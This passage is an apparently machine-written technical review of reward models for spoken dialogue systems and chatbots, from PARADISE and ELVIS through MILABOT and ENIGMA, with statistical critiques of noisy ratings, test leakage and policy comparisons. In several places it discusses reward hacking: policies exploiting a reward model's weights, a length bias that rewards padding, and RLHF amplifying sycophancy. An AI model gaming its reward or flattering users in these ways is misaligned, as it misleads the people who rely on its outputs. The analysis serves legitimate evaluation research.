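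The researchers still recommended expert ratings, which are cheaper and easier to predict. The first reason is strong, since asking real callers to rate every turn would annoy them. Predictability is weaker evidence, because experts may be consistent about things that users don't care about. Even people find the experts' scale difficult. Ultes reports human performance of 0.69 UAR on it, compared with 0.54 for his best model. The human figure is a useful reference point, but a model could exceed it, since individual people also make errors.

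Paid subjects introduce a different error when they stray from the set task. Su and colleagues needed about 850 dialogues to obtain 500 usable ones, which implies that measured and reported success agreed only about 59% of the time during training. A reward model that predicted measured success perfectly would have contradicted the users in the other 41% of dialogues. Many of these errors go in the same direction, towards failure, so more dialogues would not cancel them out.

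### How many ratings a policy comparison needs

Noisy ratings also make it hard to tell whether training on a reward model has improved the policy. To compare the average ratings of two policies, researchers need approximately

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

rated dialogues per policy, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings and $\delta$ is the difference they want to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. With a standard deviation of 1.5 on a five-point scale, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 3,500 dialogues per policy. A difference of 0.5 takes only about 140.

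Su and colleagues' final test had 300 dialogues per system. Users gave the system trained with the neural reward model an average quality rating of 3.94 out of 5, against 3.77 for the baseline, with standard errors of 0.068 and 0.087. The difference of 0.17 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.39. This supports their conclusion that the new system was at least as good, or at most very slightly worse, but does not establish that it was better. A test of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 or more. Each system's result also combined three separately trained policies, and the interval does not include the uncertainty from having so few training runs.

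Collecting more dialogues is more useful here than having several people rate each one, because the dialogues themselves vary in quality. Having each user rate both systems can reduce the number of dialogues needed, by half if a user's two ratings correlate at 0.5.

Preference tests also need large samples. Detecting that people prefer one policy 55% of the time rather than 50% takes about 800 independent comparisons, and detecting a 52% preference takes about 4,900.

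### Is noise a good excuse for a low correlation?

Whether a developer can reasonably blame human ratings for a reward model's low correlation with them depends on how reliable the ratings are. MILABOT's correlation of 0.40 would be 80% of the ceiling if its ratings had a reliability of 0.25, but only 46% if they had a reliability of 0.75. Cumlin checked this for a model that predicts the quality of speech recordings. Its correlation was 0.87 overall, against a ceiling of 0.95, but 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion, where the ceiling was 0.70. The ratings of those recordings were less reliable, but the model also fell much further short of the ceiling. A low correlation can also mean that the model measures different aspects of quality from those the raters judge, as the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) points out.

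Random noise in human scores is also a poor explanation for one reward model scoring below another on the same test, because it lowers both models' expected scores. It does shrink the gap between them. If annotators agree with each other 73% of the time and all pairs are equally hard, a 10-point difference in true accuracy is measured as about 7 points.

Experiments largely support the view that random labeling errors average out during training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced varying shares of the training labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. Average accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter replaced, close to the result with clean labels, and still 72.2% with three-quarters replaced. It fell to 53.2% when all the labels were random.

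Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If 80% of people prefer response A and 30% of labels are flipped at random, 62% of the labels still favor A. With enough data, a model can learn that A is better, but it will underestimate by how much. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy held up well as the researchers flipped more labels, while the models' confidence moved towards 50%. The smaller score differences may still matter when developers combine the reward with fixed penalties.

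Errors that consistently favour one kind of response do not average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the reward model learns such errors as if they were real preferences, and that more data does not reliably remove them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines annotators who favour answers that agree with the opinion in the prompt. Including equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a debate does not solve the problem, because the model can learn to reward agreement with whichever side the prompt takes. The paper conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. If so, users' own ratings would be more biased than those of outside annotators.

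Reliability statistics cannot reveal a bias that all raters share, because they count it as part of the true score. Suppose ratings are the sum of three unrelated parts: real quality with a variance of 1, a bonus for length with a variance of 1, and random error with a variance of 2. One reward model predicts quality perfectly and ignores length, while another learns both quality and the bonus.

| Correlation with | Quality only | Quality plus length bonus |
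|---|---|---|
| One person's rating | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The average of very many ratings | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Real quality | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The biased model does better on both tests against human ratings, and training a policy on it would reward padding. Adding raters makes its score perfect without making it any less biased. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) similarly warns that when developers use the same group of people to train and evaluate a model, a good result shows that the model fits those people's judgements, but not that the judgements capture what the developers care about. To expose the length bonus, developers would need raters who do not favor longer responses, or test pairs in which both responses are equally long.

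## Did better reward predictors train better task-oriented systems?

Telephone services can help answer this question because researchers can train a policy on a reward model and then check whether callers got what they rang for. Reward models with decent test scores have generally produced systems that worked, but this does not show that a better predictor produces a better system. Ultes came closest to testing that, and in his simulations a clear improvement in test scores made almost no difference to task success.

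### PARADISE and the email system

The earliest of these reward models came from *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997), a method for evaluating spoken dialogue systems. It assumes that user satisfaction rises with task success and falls with measures such as the dialogue's length and the number of misunderstandings. Researchers collect dialogues and satisfaction surveys, then fit a linear regression that gives each measurement a weight. They can then estimate satisfaction without a survey.

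*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) used such a regression to train ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone. The training data came from 219 calls, three from each of 73 users, with set tasks such as finding out when and where a meeting was. ELVIS chose at random between leading the caller step by step and letting the caller take the initiative. It also chose at random among three ways of summarising a folder and three ways of presenting several matching messages. After each call the user filled in a survey, and the answers added up to a satisfaction score between 8 and 40.

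Four measurements turned out to predict that score:

$$\text{performance} = 0.27\,\text{Comp} + 0.54\,\text{MRS} - 0.09\,\text{BargeIn} + 0.15\,\text{Reject}.$$

*Comp* is whether the user reported completing the task, *MRS* is a score for how well ELVIS recognised speech during the call, *BargeIn* is the rate at which the user interrupted, and *Reject* is the rate at which ELVIS said it had not understood. Walker normalised the measurements first, so the weights are comparable, and recognition counts twice as much as completion. The function explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction, a correlation of about 0.62. In a tenfold test, it explained 37% on the training portions and 38% on the held-out ones. The held-out calls were a random sample, so many came from people whose other calls were in the training portion, but a function with only four weights can memorise little about individual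 users.

The positive weight on rejections looks like a mistake, since it gives ELVIS credit for failing to understand. It probably arises because the recognition score already accounts for rejections, and the regression corrects for counting them too heavily. The weight is harmless in prediction, but a system trained to maximize the score could exploit it. ELVIS had few ways to do so.

Walker then gave each training call its predicted performance as a reward at the end, and nothing before that. A form of Q-learning worked out the value of each choice $a$ in each state $s$ of the dialogue:

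$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is how often that choice led to state $s'$ in the 219 calls. The values are calculated backwards from the ends of the calls, and the learned policy takes the choice with the highest value in each state. It led the caller step by step, and when several messages matched a request, it listed them and began reading the first. For summaries, Walker departed slightly from the learned policy, using the method with the highest average value throughout, because the policy's choice at the start depended on the caller's progress through the experimental task, information a real service would not have.

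Six new users tested the learned policy in 18 calls. Their average satisfaction was 31.7, compared with 27.5 in the training calls, a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). This comparison slightly favors the learned policy, because the training average includes calls in which ELVIS had randomly picked the worse style of initiative. The training calls in which ELVIS led the caller averaged 28.9, so always using that style would account for about a third of the gain.

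It is also unclear whether satisfaction rose because of the factors in the reward model. Of the four measurements, only completion improved, from 85% to 94%. Recognition stayed about the same (0.81 against 0.82), rejections did not change, and users interrupted more. The new calls were also longer, at 26 user turns against 20. With six people, the increase in satisfaction could partly reflect who they were. The experiment shows that a predictor that explains well under half of the variance can produce a reasonable policy, but Walker fitted only one reward function, so the experiment can't show what a better one would have achieved.

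The weights also may not suit another system. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests that fitted the regression on one system's calls and applied it to another's. The fit was much better on a system called TOOT than on one called ANNIE, and the method could not distinguish between groups of users.

### Training on task completion instead

A second telephone experiment, reported in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, did not use a satisfaction predictor. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) built NJFun, a guide to things to do in New Jersey. The reward was +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's task, and −1 otherwise. From 311 calls by 54 people, NJFun learned when to ask open questions and when to confirm the caller's answers.

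Completion rose from 52% with the training version to 64% with the learned policy, which was tested on 21 new callers. The increase fell just short of significance (p = 0.059), although a more lenient measure of completion improved significantly. None of the five user ratings changed significantly, and callers' willingness to use NJFun regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72 out of 5. The learned policy did worse than the training version on each caller's first two tasks but better on the last four, so it may have suited people who had already had some practice.

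NJFun therefore got better at what its reward measured, but users apparently didn't notice. This gives some support for predicting satisfaction, as Walker did. The choice of reward depends on the system, though. Walker pointed out that task completion would have been useless as a reward for ELVIS because users could finish their tasks with any of its strategies.

### Predicting success in restaurant calls

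For their 2015 restaurant guide, Su and colleagues tried several networks as reward models, all trained on simulated dialogues. At each turn, the network received the user's most likely meaning, the system's current estimates of what the user wanted, the system's action and the turn number. Some networks predicted success or failure, while others directly predicted the return, which is 20 for success minus the number of turns.

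Both tests used simulated dialogues. The easier one had 1,000 dialogues, about half of them successful, and the simulator corrupted 15% of the user's meanings. The harder one had 12,000 dialogues from policies at every stage of learning, with corruption rates from 0% to 45%. After training on 18,000 dialogues, all the networks identified success correctly more than 93% of the time. The recurrent networks, which read the dialogue turn by turn, had a root mean squared error in the return of about 3 on the easier test and 5 on the harder one.

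For a network that only classifies success, these two scores measure the same thing. The system can count the turns exactly, so the return is wrong only if the success label is wrong, and then it is wrong by 20. If a share $e$ of the labels are wrong,

$$\text{RMSE} = 20\sqrt{e},$$

which gives 3 when 2.25% are wrong and 5.3 when 7% are. Awarding 10 points to every dialogue without looking at it would give an RMSE of 10 on the balanced test, so the networks had learned a great deal. With only 1,000 training dialogues the success classifiers held up best, and Su and colleagues chose the recurrent one to train policies.

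They then trained three policies with paid users, 500 dialogues each, starting from random behaviour. The baseline system had access to each user's task and learned only from dialogues where the user's report and the program's check agreed. In the final test, users of the predictor-trained system reported success in 89.5% of dialogues, against 84.9% for the baseline. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 10 percentage points. The quality ratings also favoured the predictor-trained system (3.94 against 3.77), but not conclusively.

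The predictor therefore replaced knowledge of the task with no visible loss in performance, and it could use every dialogue, which is what matters for a real service. The result does not show that the predictor's accuracy caused the small lead, because the baseline may simply have learned less about ordinary callers from its filtered dialogues. Separating the two explanations would require training policies in the same system with deliberately worse predictors, say 80% and 90% accurate.

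A companion paper put a return predictor to a safer use. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, kept the ordinary success reward and added a bonus at each turn:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t),$$

where $b_t$ is the system's belief about the user at turn $t$ and $\phi$ is the network's output. With $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses over a whole dialogue cancel except for the first and last values of $\phi$. If those two are the same for every dialogue, the bonuses can't change which policy is best, and a poor predictor can only slow learning down. The network had slightly lower error than two alternatives, though the difference wasn't significant. With it, policies learned faster early on, both in simulation and with paid users.

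### Asking users only when unsure

The 2015 predictor needed a simulated user, which takes a lot of work to build and only roughly resembles a real one. In 2016 Su and colleagues instead trained the predictor on users' own reports while the policy was learning. They used a Gaussian process, which estimates the probability of success from similar earlier dialogues and how uncertain that estimate is. The system asked users more often at first. After that, it asked whether a call had succeeded only if the estimated probability was between 0.15 and 0.85, and otherwise used the prediction.

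Each policy needed about 150 ratings over 850 training dialogues. Between dialogues 400 and 500, users reported success 91.7% of the time with the new system, 90.7% with a system trained directly on every user's report, and 89.0% with one that used the earlier simulation-trained network. These differences could be due to chance. Between dialogues 500 and 850, the new system did significantly better than the one trained on every report (90.9% against 87.1%). Su and colleagues attribute this to careless ratings, which the Gaussian process partly smooths out and the other system treats as correct.

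The predictor's own test scores look less impressive:

| User's report | Dialogues | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 204 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Success | 1,892 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The predictor's accuracy was 95%, but always predicting success would have been right 90% of the time. About 98 dialogues that users called failures earned the full 20 points. These figures exclude the 454 dialogues on which the predictor was uncertain enough to trigger a request for user feedback, which were presumably the hardest.

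A reward model that missed nearly half of the failures still trained a better policy than the users' reports did. One reason may be that some of the "missed" failures were successful dialogues with the wrong target score. Another possible reason is that failures were rare by this stage, so wrong rewards affected only about one predicted dialogue in twenty. A developer who rejected the reward model for its low recall would have discarded a useful one.

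### Old and new estimators of interaction quality

Task success doesn't measure how tiresome a call was. In *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) instead trained policies on estimated *interaction quality*, the five-point expert label from the bus information line. Their estimator was a support vector machine, a standard classifier, with 16 inputs describing how the call was going, such as the speech recogniser's confidence and how often the system had repeated a question. None of the inputs was specific to buses, so the same estimator could score calls about restaurants, hotels or laptops.

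In simulation without noise, policies trained on the quality reward had about the same task success as those trained on the task-success reward. With noise, they sometimes did worse. Success differed significantly in four of the 18 combinations of domain and noise level, and it was higher with the task-success reward in all four. The largest difference was for Cambridge hotels, where success was 66% with the quality reward and 79% with the task-success reward. The estimator's inputs did not include the caller's goal, so it could not give a lower score to a smooth call that recommended the wrong hotel.

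Ultes and colleagues also trained restaurant policies with paid users, two for each kind of reward. Users reported about the same success with the quality reward as with the success reward, but their satisfaction ratings were slightly higher and the system repeated itself less. Training directly on users' ratings gave slightly higher satisfaction than the quality reward, but required asking every caller for a rating.

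Ultes later replaced the support vector machine with a neural network that reads the turns in both directions and uses attention to weight them by importance. Comparing the two estimators fairly required fixing a flaw in how earlier studies had tested them.

### The leak between training and test calls

Those studies had put overlapping parts of the same call in both the training and the test data. With ten random folds, the version of a test item one turn shorter has about a 90% chance of being in the training data, and so does the version one turn longer. Only about one test item in a hundred has neither. The quality of a call seldom changes much in one turn, so a network can do well by recognising the call and repeating the training label from the turn before or after.

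The table gives the unweighted average recall (UAR) of each estimator under both kinds of split.

| Estimator | Same call on both sides | Whole calls kept together |
|---|---|---|
| One-directional network | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Two-directional network | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| One-directional with attention | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Two-directional with attention | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.44 |

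The leak made the networks without attention look better than those with it, and keeping calls together reversed that ranking. It also inflated the networks' scores by more than twice as much as those of the support vector machine, which had less capacity to memorise. A developer comparing models on the leaky test would have chosen the wrong network and overestimated its advantage. The training times are also consistent with memorisation, since the networks were still improving after about 100 passes through the data with the leak but peaked after 8 to 40 without it.

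### Better estimates, similar policies

On the sound test, the new estimator was clearly better than the old one. Besides the higher UAR, it had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 against 0.69 and a weighted kappa of 0.65 against 0.53. Ultes then trained policies on each estimator and on task success in five simulated domains, with three runs for each combination of domain, noise level and reward. The averages over the five domains were:

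| Simulated error rate | Success, task-success reward | Success, old estimator | Success, new estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 15% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

At 15% error, the gap between the estimators is 0.02. Each average covers 1,500 test dialogues, so sampling alone gives that gap a standard error of about 0.011, and differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. Across the 15 combinations of domain and noise level, the new estimator's policies succeeded more often in eight, less often in four and equally often in three, and only one difference was significant. The new estimator's policies also tended to finish sooner, by about half a turn at the two higher noise levels.

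This is weak evidence of a small benefit, and a reader would expect more from a ten-point gain in recall and a rise in correlation from 0.69 to 0.81. At zero noise, every reward already led to 98% success, which left almost no room to improve. The more basic problem is that these estimators predict quality rather than success. A better estimate of quality should improve how callers feel about the call, but the experiment has a gap there.

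Ultes used the same estimators to supply the rewards and to measure satisfaction. The old and new estimators each scored the policies trained on their own rewards and the policies trained on task success. The table shows how much higher each estimator scored the policies trained on its rewards, on the five-point scale.

| Simulated error rate | Old estimator's lead, by its own scores | New estimator's lead, by its own scores |
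|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 15% | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.19 |

By these figures, the less accurate predictor trained the more satisfying policies. But a policy that learns to raise a score will usually raise it, whether by pleasing callers or by finding dialogues that the estimator overrates, and the less accurate estimator may have overrated more dialogues. The two estimators also gave different scores to the common baseline, the task-success policies, which received 2.76 and 3.02 at 15% error.

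Ultes acknowledged that the policies were naturally better at what they had been trained to optimise but, given the 2017 experiment, thought real users were unlikely to reverse the result. That experiment is reasonable support for using interaction quality as a reward, but it is little evidence of whether the new estimator is a better reward than the old one. *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains* (Ultes and Maier, 2021) covers both the new estimator and policy learning from real users, but its abstract compares the quality reward with users' own reports of satisfaction and success, not with the older estimator. An easy partial remedy would be to have each estimator score the other's policies, but it would be better to have people who did not supply the training labels judge them.

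### Few actions and familiar dialogues

All these systems chose from short lists of actions. ELVIS had two or three options at each choice point, all designed to be sensible. The restaurant guide chose among 20 types of action, and Ultes's systems among 16 to 25. Templates or fixed prompts then supplied the wording. A policy could therefore ask unnecessary questions, but it couldn't invent a new way of talking that happened to get a high score from the reward model.

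That kept the training dialogues close to the test dialogues. The policy Walker tested was one of the combinations ELVIS had already tried at random. Su and colleagues built their harder test from policies that were learning from scratch, so it included both clumsy early dialogues and competent later ones. Good scores on that test were evidence that the predictor would work on most of the dialogues it would have to score, though the test didn't account for differences between simulated and human callers.

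Rojas-Barahona shows what can happen without that match. Her best quality estimator used the words of the dialogue instead of the recogniser's statistics, and it slightly outscored Ultes's network on the bus-line calls, with a UAR of 0.55, a kappa of 0.74 and a Spearman correlation of 0.83. As a reward for a simulated bus service with six search constraints, it led to 97% task success, against 81% for a reward based on actual success. The estimator probably did better because a success reward gives every failed call zero, while a quality estimate can give partial credit to a call that nearly worked, which helps when the policy has only 1,000 dialogues to learn from. With four constraints, an easier task, both rewards led to 99% success.

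She then used the same estimator to train a restaurant guide. Success averaged 44% and varied widely between runs, while training with the task-success reward gave 99%. The estimator had learned to tell good calls from bad ones by the wording of conversations about buses, and conversations about restaurants used different words. Its bus-line scores gave no sign of this problem. The failure could be detected only because the simulator had a record of which restaurant each user wanted, so success could be checked directly.

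## What happened when chatbots were trained on predicted user reactions?

A small-talk chatbot has no set task, such as finding a restaurant, so a program can't check whether a chat succeeded. Developers have to rely on users' reactions, including the ratings they leave, whether they keep talking and what they say next. MILABOT was trained on predictions of such reactions, and the record of that training is unusually complete. Serban and colleagues reported their predictors' test scores, their forecasts for the policies they trained, and live users' ratings of those policies.

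In the first live test, the two policies trained on predicted user ratings did no better than a hand-written rule. A policy trained on predicted crowd ratings came first, but it lost its lead in later tests.

### MILABOT's two predictors

MILABOT had two reward models. The *response scorer* predicted how a crowd worker would rate a single reply. The *rating predictor*, the only one Serban and colleagues call a reward model, predicted the rating a user would give the whole chat.

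| | Response scorer | Rating predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 199,678 crowd labels | 4,340 rated dialogues |
| Share kept for the test | 38,831 labels | 1,085 dialogues |
| Pearson correlation | 0.40 | Not reported |
| Spearman correlation | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| MSE | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| MSE of the constant baseline | 1.30 | 0.99 |
| $R^2$ | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The rating predictor has a lower MSE than the response scorer but is a much weaker model, since predicting the average every time does almost as well. The response scorer's error is close to the lowest possible for its correlation ($1.30 \times (1-0.40^2) = 1.09$), so rescaling its predictions would hardly help. The replies it selected from the labelled test data had an average crowd rating of 2.63, compared with 2.25 for the hand-written rule. About 46% of the scorer's selections were still labelled "poor" or "very poor".

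Serban and colleagues attribute the rating predictor's low correlation to the small number of dialogues and to the many factors besides the replies that influence a rating. Speech recognition is one such factor, although the recogniser's confidence correlated only weakly with the ratings (0.05 to 0.09).

The team also left out all unrated chats, many of which were probably poor. They compare this to a medical study in which some patients' outcomes are unknown. The correlation of 0.19 therefore applies only to people who stay to give a rating. The omission doesn't explain why the correlation is low, because the test data left out the same kind of user.

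The rating predictor's design suggests a further problem, which is that most of its features could not affect which reply scored highest. It was a linear regression on 23 features, and 14 of them described only the conversation so far, for example its length or the sentiment of the user's last remark. These features were the same for every candidate reply at a given turn, so in a linear model they raised or lowered all the candidates' scores equally. Of the nine that could change the ranking, six came from the response scorer and its flag for fixed replies, two measured the reply's length, and one marked replies made up entirely of very common words.

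The correlation of 0.19 is pooled, so it could come largely from recognising which chats were going well rather than which replies were good. A within-context correlation can't be calculated from these data, because each history in the log has only one reply and one rating.

### Six policies and three live tests

The first live test compared six ways of choosing a reply:

- The *rule* used an answer from Evi, Amazon's question-answering service, if there was one. Otherwise it used a reply from Alicebot, a set of hand-written templates.
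- The *scorer policy* used the reply that the response scorer rated highest.
- The *tuned scorer* started as the response scorer, which the team then adjusted to reproduce the rating predictor's output on recorded chats.
- The *log-trained policy* learned from users' actual ratings of recorded chats. Its algorithm, REINFORCE, raises the probability of replies that occurred in well-rated chats.
- The *log-trained policy with predictions* used the same algorithm, but with the rating predictor's output in place of the actual ratings.
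- The *simulator policy* learned by Q-learning in a simulation of users, with the response scorer supplying the reward.

The simulator assigned each point in a conversation to one of 60 states, based on the kind of remark the user had just made, its sentiment and whether it was generic. After each reply, it predicted the next state and continued from a real recorded conversation in that state. The policy could therefore learn from a reply's effects on later turns, which the response scorer does not take into account. Distant effects had little influence because the discount factor was at most 0.5, so a reward three turns later counted for an eighth of its value or less.

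MILABOT assigned each user to a policy at random, and the team discarded ratings from returning users. The table gives the average ratings, with 95% intervals. Each policy had about 200 users in the first test, 600 in the second and 300 in the third.

| Policy | 29 July to 6 August 2017 | 6 to 15 August | 15 to 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 2.86 ± 0.22 | | |
| Scorer policy | 2.80 ± 0.21 | | |
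| Tuned scorer | 2.74 ± 0.21 | | |
| Log-trained policy | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |
| Log-trained policy with predictions | 2.84 ± 0.23 | | |
| Simulator policy | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |

The first test gives no sign that the rating predictor helped. Tuning the response scorer to match the predictor lowered the average from 2.80 to 2.74, and using predicted instead of actual ratings lowered the log-trained policy's average from 2.86 to 2.84. But the 95% intervals for these differences extend about 0.3 in each direction, so the predictor could have helped or harmed moderately. The test also doesn't show that the tuned scorer was worse than the rule, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 in favour of the rule to 0.18 in favour of the tuned scorer.

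The simulator policy beat the scorer policy by 0.35, with an interval from about 0.06 to 0.64. Both policies relied on the same response scorer, so predictive accuracy can't explain the difference. The simulator policy may have done better because it took the next few turns into account. It chose fewer of Alicebot's generic replies and more facts, opening questions and material from the *Washington Post*. Its replies also contained more noun phrases (1.98 on average, against 1.75 for the scorer policy). Serban and colleagues call this a risk-tolerant strategy, because a specific reply can engage the user but can also derail the conversation.

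The team reports that the simulator policy was significantly better than all five others on a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test based on the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the comparison with the rule. Neither test accounts for the team making five comparisons with whichever policy ranked first.

The ranking from the first test did not hold in the next two. The log-trained policy led by 0.14 in the second test and the simulator policy led by 0.03 in the third, but neither difference was significant. Weighting all three tests by their precision puts the two policies within 0.02 of each other, with a 95% interval of about ±0.13. The retests left out the other four policies, so the evidence for the simulator policy's advantage over the scorer policy and the rule comes from only one week of ratings.

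The difference between the two policies varied slightly more from test to test than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.04), so the users may have changed. Serban and colleagues suggest that fewer children used MILABOT as the school year began, and that adults who had tried rival chatbots were less tolerant of risky replies. This explanation fits the second test better than the third, when term had begun but the simulator policy again matched the other policy.

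*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) adds that the team made small improvements to the system before the second test. Both reports still treat the log-trained policy's later scores as evidence that it beat the policies in the first test. That comparison is unreliable because both the users and the system had changed. The log-trained policy and the rule each scored 2.86 in the only test that included both.

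### What the team's forecasts predicted

The team forecast each policy's performance in three ways, the simplest of which was to average the crowd ratings of the replies it chose from the labelled test data. This forecast put the scorer policy 0.38 ahead of the rule, but live users rated the scorer policy 0.06 below the rule. One reason may be that the policies did not control every turn. If a generator produced a fixed reply that took priority, such as an answer to a direct question, MILABOT used it under every policy.

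The second forecast came from running each policy in the simulator. The scorer policy and the simulator policy tied for first, with an average reward of −0.15 per turn on a scale from −2 to 2, so this forecast did not predict the simulator policy's lead in the first live test. The tuned scorer did worst of the trained policies, at −0.73. Because the simulator's reward was the response scorer's own prediction, this low score shows only that the response scorer and the rating predictor disagreed about which replies were good. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018), a later paper on the same experiment, instead takes it as a sign that the rating predictor performs poorly.

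The third forecast estimated each policy's user rating from logged chats with earlier versions of MILABOT. This is called *off-policy evaluation*, and the usual method is *importance weighting*. Suppose the old system told a joke 20% of the time in some situation, and a new policy would do so 60% of the time. Each logged joke gets a weight of 3, because the new policy would joke three times as often. The weight of a whole conversation is the product of the weights of its turns. Ten turns with a weight of 3 give 59,049, so a few chats can largely determine the estimate.

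To avoid this, Serban and colleagues truncated the product and kept only the current turn's weight:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{t=1}^{T_d} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}\, r_t.$$

Here $D$ is the number of logged chats and $T_d$ the number of turns in chat $d$. The reward $r_t$ is the user's rating divided by the number of turns, or 0 if the user's next remark was negative. Truncation makes the estimate steadier but biased, because it estimates what would happen if the new policy chose one reply in a conversation that the old system otherwise conducted. If the new policy insults users at the start, for example, the estimate still credits it with the friendly later turns from the old system's chats.

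The forecast for the tuned scorer was 0.94, although no user can give a rating below 1. Setting some turns to zero lowers the estimates, but fewer than a tenth of users' remarks in the live tests were negative, so this can account for only a small part of the shortfall. The weights themselves are a likelier cause. At any turn, they should average 1 over the replies the old system might have chosen:

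$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h) = 1.$$

The truncated weights in a chat should therefore add up, on average, to its number of turns, whichever policy is being evaluated. Serban and colleagues published these totals as estimates of dialogue length, and they differ widely:

| Policy | Forecast rating | Total weight per chat | Forecast divided by weight | First live test |
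|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-trained policy | 2.45 | 10.08 | 0.243 | 2.86 |
| Simulator policy | 2.08 | 8.28 | 0.251 | 3.15 |
| Scorer policy | 2.06 | 8.19 | 0.252 | 2.80 |
| Log-trained policy with predictions | 1.29 | 5.02 | 0.257 | 2.84 |
| Tuned scorer | 0.94 | 3.66 | 0.257 | 2.74 |

The fourth column is almost constant, so the forecasts differ because the weights have different totals, and hardly at all because the policies favoured replies from better-rated chats. After dividing by the weights, the two policies with the lowest forecasts are very slightly ahead. The totals could be wrong if the test set was too small, or if the new policies preferred replies that the old system had rarely or never used.

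The forecast ranking nevertheless has a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with the live ranking, but a random ordering of five policies does at least as well about 7% of the time. Four of the five live averages are also too close together to rank with any confidence. Serban and colleagues advised taking the forecasts "with a grain of salt", noting that the truncated weights bias the estimate and that they had trained the log-trained policy to maximise it.

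### Estimating human scores from other systems' logs

Later methods avoid some of these faults. ENIGMA, which Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, introduced, does not need the old system's probabilities. It trains a neural network to estimate a ratio $\zeta_i$ for each logged conversation, which says how much more common the conversation would be under the new policy than it is in the log. The estimated human score is a weighted average of the logged scores $R_i$:

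$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\sum_i \zeta_i R_i}{\sum_i \zeta_i}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest scores in the log, so it cannot produce MILABOT's 0.94. When Jiang and colleagues skipped this step for two of their systems, the method failed to estimate the true scores.

They tested ENIGMA on 24 flight-booking systems, each with 100 human-rated dialogues, and on 29 chatbots with 3,316 rated dialogues between them. For each system, ENIGMA used only the logs of the others. The comparison method, self-play, has the system talk to a simulated partner and scores the resulting dialogues. These are the average Pearson correlations with human scores:

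| Test | ENIGMA | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| All flight-booking systems | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Only the reasonably good ones | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Chatbots | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Chatbots, with a tenth of the data | 0.73 | Not reported |
| Chatbots, without logs from similar systems | 0.65 | 0.36 |

The first three results for ENIGMA are very strong, but they are system-level correlations, which tend to be high. They also depend on having logs from similar systems. Jiang and colleagues explain that no off-policy method can be accurate when the new policy often behaves in ways that are rare in the logs. The human agents in the original flight-booking data almost always booked the right ticket, so the data had no examples of the systems' typical failures. Jiang and colleagues therefore collected new dialogues from imperfect systems. The last row is the most relevant to reinforcement learning, which can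 move a policy away from every system in the logs. None of the finished systems that Jiang and colleagues evaluated had been trained to maximise ENIGMA's estimate.

In *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) trained a *critic* for each task-oriented system they evaluated. A critic is a network that estimates how likely a dialogue is to succeed if the system takes over from a given point. They trained the critics on the MultiWOZ conversations between people, so the systems did not have to talk to anyone to be evaluated. Paid users then held 400 dialogues with each of four systems. The critics' estimates correlated at 0.755 with the success rates users reported and at 0.713 with their ratings.

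With only four systems, unrelated scores would have a correlation of 0.755 or stronger, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The critics' estimates also didn't match success rates. They ranged from 49% to 52%, while users reported success in 55% to 91% of dialogues. A user simulator reached a correlation of 0.99, but developers have to build a new one for each kind of service.

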